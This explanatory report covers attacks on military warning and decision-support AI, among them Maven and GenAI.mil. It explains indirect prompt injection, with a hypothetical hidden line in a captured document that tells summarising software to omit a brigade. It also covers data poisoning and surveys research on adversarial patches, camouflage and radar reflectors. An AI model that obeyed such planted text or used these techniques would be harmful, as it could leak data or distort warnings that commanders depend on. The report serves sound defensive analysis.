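# Prompt injection and adversarial examples against military early-warning and decision-support AI

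## Where AI sits in military warning and decision support

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite images and radar returns, to combine many reports into a warning, and to summarise intelligence for commanders. Much of the input to these tools comes from sources an opponent controls or can influence, such as its own vehicles, its radio traffic, web pages it can edit, and documents it expects to be captured. The opponent can use these sources to attack the tools. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. *Prompt injection* is text or other content that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Most public evidence on both comes from laboratory tests and civilian products, and how well it applies to military use depends on which systems armed forces have deployed and what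 inputs reach them.

An *early-warning system* consists of the sensors, software and people that look for signs of a coming attack and alert decision-makers. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and offers assessments or options, while a person decides. In practice the two overlap. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes US missile-warning data flowing continuously into the tools that lay out options for leaders.

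### From sensor to commander

Suppose a mobile missile launcher leaves its garrison during a crisis. A satellite photographs it at the edge of a wood, and a local news page mentions a military convoy on a nearby road. The photograph and the news report are both on their way to a commander.

Intelligence collection produces far more data than people can review. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its version of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting.

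The opponent has the most freedom at this stage. It can repaint its own launcher, park a decoy beside it or lay a printed pattern on its roof. It can transmit radio traffic meant to be intercepted, edit a news page, email an address that analysts monitor, or leave a laptop in a building it is about to abandon. None of this requires logging in to the defender's systems. Paul Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, compares false data planted in this way to "cognitive land mines".

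A detection model then scans the imagery. Developers train it on pictures people have labelled, and for each new picture it typically outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The paint and the decoy take effect at this stage, without any new input from the opponent. In Maven, the box appears in yellow on the user's screen, and a person confirms or rejects the label. Human checking can catch a wrong label, but it offers less protection when the model misses the launcher altogether, because there is no box to check.

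*Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one picture or judgement. The software has to work out whether a shape in a satellite image, a radar return and a burst of radio traffic come from the same object. An opponent can make a false object look corroborated by deceiving two of those sensors, say with a decoy that carries a transmitter, though this is harder than fooling one camera.

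Next, a language model may turn the fused picture into prose. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, who said that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns in them over time. The model may also use *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents from a store or the web and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The news page reaches the model this way. The model receives its operator's instructions and the fetched page as one run of text, so it can follow a sentence on the page that is written as an instruction.

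The analyst reads the summary, checks it against whatever sources there is time to open, and passes it on. If the check is a web search, the opponent may have written some of the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says users of these systems must watch for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, especially under stress. Some reports may have no analyst at this stage. Tom's Hardware quotes Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency for satellite intelligence, as saying Maven would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. He was describing one report template, but added that he wanted to use the method for everything.

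The commander sees a map that either shows the launcher or doesn't. The opponent cannot write to this screen, only to the material behind it. In a targeting task, Maven can compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the strike from the same interface. In a warning task, the commander has to judge what the movement means, and software helps less with that. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that fast warnings can push leaders into visible precautions before they understand what they are looking at. The other side may then react to those precautions.

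### Adversarial examples, prompt injection and data poisoning

To create an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an image *x* that a model *f* correctly labels as *y*. The attacker then looks for a change *d*, among the changes it can actually make, for which *f*(*x* + *d*) is not *y*, or is one particular wrong label. For example, *d* might be a pattern painted on a missile launcher that leads the model to label it a bus. Ordinary camouflage hides a vehicle from people as well as from software, but an attacker fits an adversarial pattern to the model, so a person looking at the same picture may still see a missile launcher with an odd paint job.

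In *indirect* prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads for its task, without using the chat window. For example, a supply report on an abandoned laptop might contain a line, in type too pale to notice, telling any software that summarises the file to leave out one brigade. An analyst who asks for a summary would never see the line.

*Data poisoning* means planting corrupted material in a model's training data or in the data store it retrieves from. An opponent could post thousands of photographs of fuel lorries captioned as missile launchers and wait for a developer to collect them for training. The model would then be compromised before any crisis began. The categories overlap, since a planted document that also contains instructions is both poisoned data and a prompt injection.

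These attacks differ from ordinary hacking, in which an intruder steals a password or exploits a software flaw to get into a network. Here the attacker can stay outside the network, and the software processes the input as it was designed to. Jamming floods a sensor with noise, and the operator usually notices that the picture has gone, whereas an adversarial example leaves the sensor working and the system's output looking normal.

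An ordinary model error can be hard to tell from an attack because the output can look identical. CSET warns that models tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, even with no opponent involved. Scharre recalls that the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 under human supervision, partly because the operators did not understand what the automation was doing. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a case of relying on AI-assisted assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. Accidents like these show that bad output can get past people, but they give little idea of how often a deliberate attack would succeed, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails.

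An attacker's ability to find inputs that fool a model depends on its access to that model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how each small change to the input affects the output. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks the internals. It may be able to send inputs and see the outputs, or it may have to build a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target. Measured success rates depend heavily on the level of access. Unless it had stolen a copy of the model, an opponent facing a detection model on a classified military network would normally be in the black-box position, and might not even see the model's outputs.

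### Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to military units. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir replaced it and has been the main contractor since. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who told a conference that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which took place between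 those months. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Before Maven, analysts had to compare the outputs of several disconnected systems, some of them on paper. This was slow, but a false entry in one system did not automatically appear in the next. Combining the data into a shared picture reduces that separation.

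Maven's language-model functions matter most for prompt injection. Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed describes Maven Threads, which works on documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which gives interactive assistants tools. Maven runs on classified networks, so an outsider cannot simply log in, but an analyst can still upload a captured document containing text an outsider wrote. Anthropic's model Claude was still powering these functions when CSIS wrote, and press reports describe its use through Maven in the war with Iran. But Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out in early 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from the model within six months. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it, so outsiders do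 not know which model an attacker would now face.

GenAI.mil is a general-purpose chat platform for the Pentagon's roughly three million military and civilian staff and contractors. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude is absent because of the same dispute, although a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was illegal. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified material. Much of the expected work is paperwork for planning, policy and logistics.

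Officials have given conflicting figures for GenAI.mil's use. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about 500,000 of them almost daily. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total to date. The officials may have been counting different things. By either figure, more than half of the department's people have tried the platform.

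CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists several features through which outside text can enter the platform, including file uploads, retrieval from users' documents and answers that draw on the web. By April, staff had built 100,000 agents on it. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as search, email or databases, to carry out a task. How much these agents can do is unclear, and some may be little more than saved instructions for filling in travel forms. An opponent can also practise attacks on the public versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The military versions may behave differently, but the public ones are far better substitutes for them than any an attacker would have for a secret detection model. Mazol said that the Pentagon intends to put such models on its secret and top-secret networks too, which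 would move them closer to intelligence work.

### Missile warning and nuclear command

Missile warning is more tightly structured. According to Saltini and colleagues, US satellites look for the heat of a rocket launch, ground radars track the missile, and aircraft fill gaps. Software compares the processed data with preset thresholds. An alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems and goes to command centres, where senior officials check it against further sources. An opponent trying to produce a false alert from outside would have to cause matching errors in, for instance, an infrared satellite and a radar.

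Much of this runs automatically, but automation does not require machine learning. Agahi describes the existing US systems as semi-automated, with operators who interpret the incoming data. A fixed threshold contains no trained model for an adversarial example to exploit, though decoys and false signals can still cause errors.

Most of the publicly known machine learning for military warning and decision support is still in development. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was building software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI tools to fuse sensor data on space and missile threats. The unit wrote in its request that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", as quoted in Peck (2026), *Pentagon looks to AI to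 identify space and missile threats*. Military leaders also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising nuclear command and that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has already begun. They infer this from official statements of intent and from partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic have with the US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency above them. They also expect AI in the next version of a naval data link, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since much of the system is classified.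 But a company can help a laboratory with research, or test what its model knows about nuclear matters, without the model being used in the alert chain.

Outsiders therefore do not know whether any trained model runs in the live warning chain, what data it was trained on, or whether a language model summarises alerts for the president's advisers. They know even less about other nuclear powers. Saltini and colleagues note that China has a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, which would let it adopt new technology faster.

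An attack could also bypass the dedicated warning chain. Most US nuclear command systems also serve conventional operations, and leaders who receive a missile alert will interpret it in light of everything else they believe about the crisis. If Maven or a similar tool has misled them about the launcher in the wood, that could affect how they interpret the alert. This route is plausible but undocumented.

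### A hijacked tool, a distorted warning and a leak

A corrupted input can do harm in three main ways. It can create a *hijacked tool*, a language-model assistant that carries out the attacker's instructions, for example by altering a file or sending a message in the user's name. It can cause a *distorted warning*, where a decision-maker receives a false or slanted assessment, or none at all. It can also cause a *leak*, where an assistant passes sensitive material to someone who should not have it.

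Hijacking requires a language model and does the most damage when that model is an agent with real permissions, so the agents on GenAI.mil are an obvious concern. A leak requires a model with access to sensitive information and a channel out, such as web access or email. An isolated network narrows that channel considerably. A warning can be distorted without any language model in the chain if the pattern on the launcher's roof works and nobody checks the original photograph.

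## Adversarial examples against image analysis

An image model computes its output from thousands of pixel values, so changing them all slightly in the right directions can flip the output, even if the change to any single pixel is too small to notice. An attacker who can edit the image file can make these changes directly. Researchers disagree about how much harder the attack is for someone who can only paint the roof of a missile launcher.

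### How small changes add up

Developers train a model by calculating its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and adjusting the model's weights to bring the loss down. In a white-box attack, the attacker does the same calculation but leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, gives the direction in which each pixel has to move. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

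*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* is the altered one. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, plus or minus one, and *ε* sets how much every pixel's value changes.

A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and detects a launcher if the total is above zero. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the weights average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.0001 on average, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1. A picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, and the model no longer detects the launcher, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. Random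 noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by only about 0.01 if the weights are all of similar size, because its positive and negative effects on the total mostly cancel.

Real detection models are nonlinear, but over small changes to an image they behave enough like linear models for the method to work. Attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

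Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a many-step version in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). Their footage showed military and civilian vehicles, including a T-72 tank, at ranges from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on this footage, then used only the vehicles at 1,500 metres to compute a single faint overlay to add to every frame. It changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and they judged that an untrained viewer would not notice it.

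They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. On daytime infrared footage, the overlay cut the score from 0.86 to 0.09 at 1,000 metres, from 0.69 to 0.15 at 2,500 and from 0.40 to 0.01 at 4,000. The average cut across seven distances was 89%. The abstract gives a median above 95%, but the median in the paper's table is 90%. Random noise of the same strength cut the score by less than 1%, which is roughly what we would expect from the linear example.

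This result is a poor guide to how range affects a painted pattern, because the overlay fills the whole frame at the same strength at every range, while a pattern on a roof appears smaller as the vehicle gets farther away. The test does show how quickly range weakens the detector itself. With no attack, its score fell from 0.86 at 1,000 metres to 0.10 at 4,500, so at the longest range an attack could have lowered it only slightly further.

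The attacker would also need a way to put the overlay into the camera feed, perhaps by tampering with the equipment during maintenance or with a software update. Van Lier and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed against a well-secured military system. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an intruder who has already broken into the network hosting a model probably has more destructive options than adjusting pixels.

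### When the attacker must alter the object

An attacker who stays outside the network can only change the scene. The attacker does not control the camera's angle, its distance or the light, and a printer will not reproduce the pattern's computed colours exactly, so a pattern fitted to one exact image usually stops working.

Most researchers have turned instead to the *adversarial patch*, a printed or painted pattern placed on or near an object to make a model misread the scene. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any colour but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. People can usually spot the patch easily, and detection software can look for it.

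To make a patch survive changes in viewing conditions, the attacker computes it over many simulated photographs, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. For hiding an object, the attacker looks for the patch *p* that minimises the average of

*s*(*x*, *t*(*p*))

where *x* is a randomly chosen scene, *t* is a random rotation, resizing or change of lighting, and *s* is the detector's highest confidence that the picture contains an object. In each round, the attacker's software pastes the transformed patch into a scene, runs the detector and adjusts the patch slightly to bring *s* down. It repeats this thousands of times. Researchers usually add a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce, and another for abrupt colour changes, which are hard to print and photograph faithfully.

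An adversarial pattern designed to work everywhere is weaker than one fitted to a single image. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this in a simulated city, on a model that labels each pixel as vehicle, road and so on. A printable two-metre pattern fitted to each image separately made the model miss the vehicle in all 24 images tested. A single printable pattern, computed to work on every vehicle, succeeded in 42% of the same images.

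An attacker makes a false object appear by raising the detector's confidence instead of lowering it. Hartnett and colleagues produced false objects with patches computed to maximise the detector's overall error. When they pasted a patch into satellite images, the detector reported many objects inside the patch and missed real ones elsewhere. In images taken from aircraft, the same patch still produced false objects but no longer hid real ones. Such a patch works as a decoy, but on a launcher's roof it would hide the launcher poorly, because the false detections would mark its location.

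Adversarial patterns can also help the model they are meant to fool. In the simulated city, the model often failed to outline all of a box truck with a large, featureless body. Putting almost anything on the truck's roof, including a plain grey square, helped the model find more of it. The optimised decal also helped, only slightly less than a plain one.

### Transfer to a model the attacker cannot see

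A pattern computed against a substitute model can also work on a classified detector, because models trained on similar pictures for similar tasks tend to rely on similar features. It is hard to predict how well a pattern will transfer. One review of earlier work reports that patches made for YOLOv2 transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN, another common detector, while a second review cites patches made for YOLO that did fool it.

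Shrestha and colleagues tested transfer on eleven models. They used the internals of two of them to compute a decal, then scored it on 2,534 simulated vehicle images not used to compute it. The *attack success rate* is the share of vehicles that a model found without a decal but missed with one. For comparison, they put a plain decal of the same size in the same places. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

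| Model | Task | Internals used to compute the decal | Success rate, optimised decal | Success rate, plain decal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Labels pixels | No | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| FCN-R50 | Labels pixels | No | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Labels pixels | Yes | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Labels pixels | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| RetinaNet | Draws boxes | Yes | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | Draws boxes | No | 2.9% | 1.1% |
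| YOLOv8n | Draws boxes | No | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The decal worked best on DeepLabv3, a model it was not designed for, and hardly at all on SegFormer-B2, a larger version of a model it was designed for. It had almost no effect on the models that draw boxes around objects, the kind closest to the detection step in Maven described earlier. An opponent that never sees the target model's output would not know which of the results in the table to expect.

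Adversarial overlays can also fail to transfer between sensors. When van Lier and colleagues applied an overlay computed for one type of footage to another type, the average reduction in the detector's score fell to between 2% and 42%, depending on the two types involved. The overlay computed on visible-light footage transferred worst.

An attacker can improve its odds by computing one pattern against several models at once. It can also train a second model to imitate how the target scores a camouflaged vehicle, then search for the pattern that the second model scores lowest, as *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes. This method doesn't require the target's weights, but it does require the target's responses to many test pictures. An attacker might get those from a commercial detector, but probably not from a classified one.

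### Early tests on overhead imagery, 2020 to 2022

Military interest in these patches goes back at least to *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020), a study by TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities. The researchers pasted patches onto planes in 850 overhead images and ran the YOLOv2 detector on them. A small patch, a tenth of the width and height of the box around the plane, cut average precision to 38%, compared with 94% for random noise in the same space. Patches in duller colours were far less effective, as was a larger patch beside the plane, which lowered average precision from 99% to 83%. The researchers expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, but they did not print one.

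In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed adversarial patterns on three cars, which they photographed from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Some cars carried a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. Others stood between three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The patches and strips lowered the YOLOv3 detector's confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the placement. One car's score dropped from 0.914 to 0.288.

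In simulation, the ground strips cut confidence by more than the roof patches did, averaging 81% against 71% on the street scene. The roof patches did better outdoors. On the white car in sunlight, for example, the roof patch cut confidence by 72% and the strips by only 25%. A roof patch moves with the car, whereas ground strips lose their effect if the car stops in slightly the wrong place.

The test favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had full access to the detector, and they computed the patches from hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they later tested them. They also compared patched cars only with bare ones. In their digital tests, random patterns alone had cut confidence by 22% to 51%, so some of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof. A lower score also does not always mean a missed car. A score of 0.9 reduced by a quarter is still above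 0.5, a common cut-off for reporting a detection.

By contrast, in the desert test by Hartnett and colleagues, the researchers could not find any frame in which a patch worked as intended. A drone followed a Jeep around a property in Kern County, California, filming mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team fixed printed patches four feet square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, then ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage. In digital tests, the team's large patches had cut the precision of the two best versions from 0.45 and 0.71 to 0.02 or less.

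Printing did not cause the failure. The detector reported many false objects in close-up phone photographs of the printed patches, and a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main problem was scale. In the satellite images used to compute some of the patches, one pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a pattern 48 metres across. They printed it about forty times smaller. In a purely digital check, shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect. With one exception, they had also computed the patches without expectation over transformation, a method meant to handle such changes. The exception allowed only for the patch to double or halve in size.

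### Later tests, up to 2026

Some researchers design patterns that cover a whole vehicle and work from any side, an approach that predates the desert test. *ACTIVE* (2023), which has a co-author from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, reports that its camouflage outperformed earlier designs in tests on 15 models. Physical tests in this field can be very small, though. For *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024), the researchers printed their pattern on an ordinary colour printer, stuck it to a 1:24 scale model of an Audi and photographed it with a phone. Average precision fell to 0.529 on Faster R-CNN, so the detector still found the car much of the time.

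*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that unrestricted patterns are highly effective against vehicle detection in overhead images, while patterns that someone could realistically apply to a vehicle are less so. People easily notice most adversarial camouflage, so *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns meant to fool both drone-mounted detectors and human observers. It reports much lower detection rates on several detectors.

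Woo and Lee (2026) returned to roof patches and ground strips in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their physical results are not new. All eleven scores and the video frame totals are identical to those in Du and colleagues' paper, which the caption of the results table cites. The study therefore cannot count as a second outdoor success.

Its digital tests are new. An optimised roof patch cut YOLOv3's mean average precision from 56% to 6%, and ground strips cut it to 7%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Their control results make this doubtful for the roof patch, since a random pattern in the same place cut precision to 20%, more than two-thirds of the full drop. The optimised patch had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which it cut by an average of 73%, against 29% for the random one.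 Woo and Lee also varied the penalty on abrupt colour changes for the ground strips. The average cut in confidence was 33% with no penalty and 81% with a moderate one, but only 47% with a very heavy one, because the pattern had blurred into a nearly uniform colour.

The newest physical evidence comes from Shrestha and colleagues, in September 2026. They first printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could produce, and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. In simulation, they then compared a decal limited to these printable colours with one that used a standard digital palette. The printable decal did better on three of the six conventional pixel-labelling models and worse on some others, for reasons they could not explain.

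They then stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal, at distances scaled to match a drone's view. No decal worked. From this they calculated an upper limit of 13.3% on the true success rate, which is slightly above the 12.1% the simulation had predicted. Assuming the usual 95% confidence level, that limit corresponds to only about 21 trials. If the decals really worked 12.1% of the time, all 21 trials would still fail about one time in fifteen. The test is therefore weak evidence that the decals are useless, and they may work as often as the simulation predicted.

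### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 showed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across its wings and body. Later pictures showed other Russian aircraft covered the same way. This is the best-known wartime case that people link to fooling image-recognition software.

The link rests largely on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a panel in September 2024. According to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she was explaining why troops need to be able to retrain their own models. She gave the "classic unclassified example" of a plane pictured from above with tyres on its wings, and said that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In that passage she did not mention Russia, say why anyone had used tyres, or give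 any figures.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. That is an inference, though a reasonable one. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine was acquiring cruise missiles with infrared seekers, some of which compare the scene ahead with stored pictures of the target. Russia had also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, apparently as decoys. Others suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to give some physical protection against drones, and they could have served both purposes. A seeker that matches pictures against a stored library does not necessarily contain a trained model of the kind Moore was talking about.

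Either way, the tyres are improvised camouflage. Neither account suggests that anyone used a detector to work out where to put them, as Du and colleagues did for their patches. Tyres break up the shape and colour of a wing, and a model trained on ordinary photographs of aircraft probably had few examples of aircraft covered in tyres.

The usual remedy is to label some pictures of tyre-covered aircraft and retrain the model. (*Adversarial training*, by contrast, adds deliberately computed attacks to the training data.) Moore worried about speed, because if retraining takes six months, the opponent can switch from tyres to something else the day after it finishes. She also mentioned opponents who cover equipment with tarps or change the vehicles they use. Like adding tyres, these tactics require neither a computer nor a copy of the detector.

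### Is the physical threat overstated?

Hartnett and colleagues concluded from the desert test that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated". They also wrote that such attacks do not seriously threaten overhead detection with current models and methods, but their experiment does not support this stronger claim. They tried one attack method with patches at the wrong scale, and one of the target detectors was weak, scoring 0.05 on its own test images, against about 0.22 for the baseline model in a public competition on the same data. They acknowledged most of these limits and did not claim that every physical attack would fail. Du and colleagues had already shown that a printed patch can lower a detector's confidence outdoors, at least in favourable conditions.

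The weaker claim, that success in a digital test is a poor guide to success outdoors, has held up better. Outdoor tests since 2022 have not strengthened the case that these attacks work. Shrestha and colleagues list the desert test and Woo and Lee's study as agreeing with their failure to detect an effect, but only the desert test is independent support, given where Woo and Lee's outdoor numbers came from. Still, even in simulation, the newest printable decals beat a plain decal by less than three percentage points on every detector tested that draws bounding boxes.

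Satellite imagery looks harder to attack. None of these outdoor tests filmed a full-size printed pattern from much above 120 metres. A two-metre decal spans about 36 pixels at the resolution Shrestha and colleagues designed theirs for. At 30 centimetres per pixel, as in the satellite images Hartnett and colleagues used, it spans fewer than seven, and detail smaller than a pixel averages out. A state could afford a much larger pattern, but any analyst who opened the image would notice a printed square 48 metres across. Against drone video, the pattern has to keep working from frame to frame as the angle changes.

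These experiments used older detectors, small budgets and mostly civilian cars, and a military laboratory could have better unpublished results. But on the public evidence, an opponent hiding a launcher from overhead cameras would do better to start with a tarp and a few decoys than with an optimised patch. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack deserves serious concern only if it works at least about as well as such simple methods, and no test described here has compared the two directly. Adversarial attacks would be a more attractive option if the opponent had both a copy of the detector and access to the camera feed. Under those conditions, van Lier and colleagues cut a detector's score by 89%.

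## Adversarial signals against radar and infrared sensors

Cloud or darkness can hide a missile launcher from an ordinary camera. Radar works through both, and an infrared camera works at night because it records the heat objects give off. Researchers have begun to attack the machine-learning models that interpret data from these sensors, but they cannot simply reuse the patterns that fool models for ordinary camera images.

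### How a radar filters its input

A radar transmits a pulse and listens for echoes, which are often weaker than the background noise. To find them, the receiver compares the incoming signal with a stored copy of the pulse at every possible delay. Engineers call this *matched filtering*:

*y*(*n*) = Σ *x*(*k*) · *s̄*(*k* − *n*)

Here *x* is the received signal, *s* is the transmitted pulse and *n* is the delay, which gives the distance to the object. Each sample has a strength and a phase (its position in the wave's cycle), and the bar over *s* reverses the phase. When an echo has delay *n*, the reversed phases of *s* cancel the echo's phases, so all the terms add up. Noise has random phases, so its terms mostly cancel out.

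The radar that Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* sends a 20-microsecond pulse with a bandwidth of 10 megahertz, which gives the filter roughly 200 independent samples to add up. An echo with a strength of 1 in each sample adds up to 200, while noise of the same strength typically adds up to about 14, the square root of 200.

An attacker can work out which pixels to change in a finished radar image but cannot change them directly. The attacker can only add echoes or transmissions, and the radar's filter suppresses signals that do not resemble its pulse. A false echo that arrives 0.1 microseconds late appears 15 metres too far away. Controlling phase requires even greater precision. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving a reflector 7.5 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, so its echo cancels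 one it previously reinforced.

### Reflectors around a parked vehicle

*Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the strength and phase of each echo. Software combines the echoes as though a single antenna as long as the flight path had received them. A longer antenna gives a sharper picture, so a small radar 5 kilometres away can produce pixels 30 centimetres wide. A tank appears as a cluster of bright dots where its metal edges and corners reflect towards the radar. People find these images hard to read and tend to rely on software, so an attacker has less need to make the scene look natural.

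A cheap way to add a strong echo is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. A pulse that bounces off all three goes back the way it came. With triangular plates, the peak return is

σ = 4π*a*⁴ / (3*λ*²)

where *a* is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and *λ* is the wavelength. For a 30-centimetre reflector at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, this is 4π × 0.0081 / 0.0027, or about 38 square metres. A metal sphere would have to be 7 metres across to return as much. Doubling *a* multiplies the return by sixteen, and square plates with the same edge length return nine times as much as triangular ones.

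In *SAIPAS* (2025), Lemeire, Law and colleagues worked out where to put such reflectors to make software misidentify a vehicle. Unlike earlier studies, theirs did not assume that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look. The researchers started from MSTAR, a set of real airborne radar images from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, from all sides. They calculated the echoes of four 30-centimetre reflectors with square plates and added them to the images. Because MSTAR does not record absolute brightness, they had to assume how bright a reflector would look next to a vehicle.

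Each reflector covers about a quarter of the compass, so the four face 90 degrees apart. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best arrangements, searched for the positions and tilts that most disrupted the recognition model on average over many viewing angles. This averaging is expectation over transformation again, with the viewing angle as the random part.

The main target was AConvNet, a model built for SAR images. It correctly labels 99.6% of unaltered test images. The table shows how often reflectors made it mislabel a vehicle that it had identified correctly without them.

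| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimised | Exact angle | Up to 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% is much wider than the gap between random and optimised patches on car roofs. Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a weakness in the model and does more than add bright spots. But the random reflectors could stand anywhere in the scene and tilt at any angle, whereas the optimised arrangement for one vehicle, the 2S1 howitzer, put all four within 3.6 metres of its centre. The study did not test a fairer control, such as a soldier's best guess, with reflectors beside the vehicle and tilted towards the likely flight path.

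A wrong label also does not hide the vehicle. The model's only possible outputs were ten vehicle types, with no option for an empty scene. A launcher surrounded by reflectors might be classified as a truck, but it would also appear brighter in the image.

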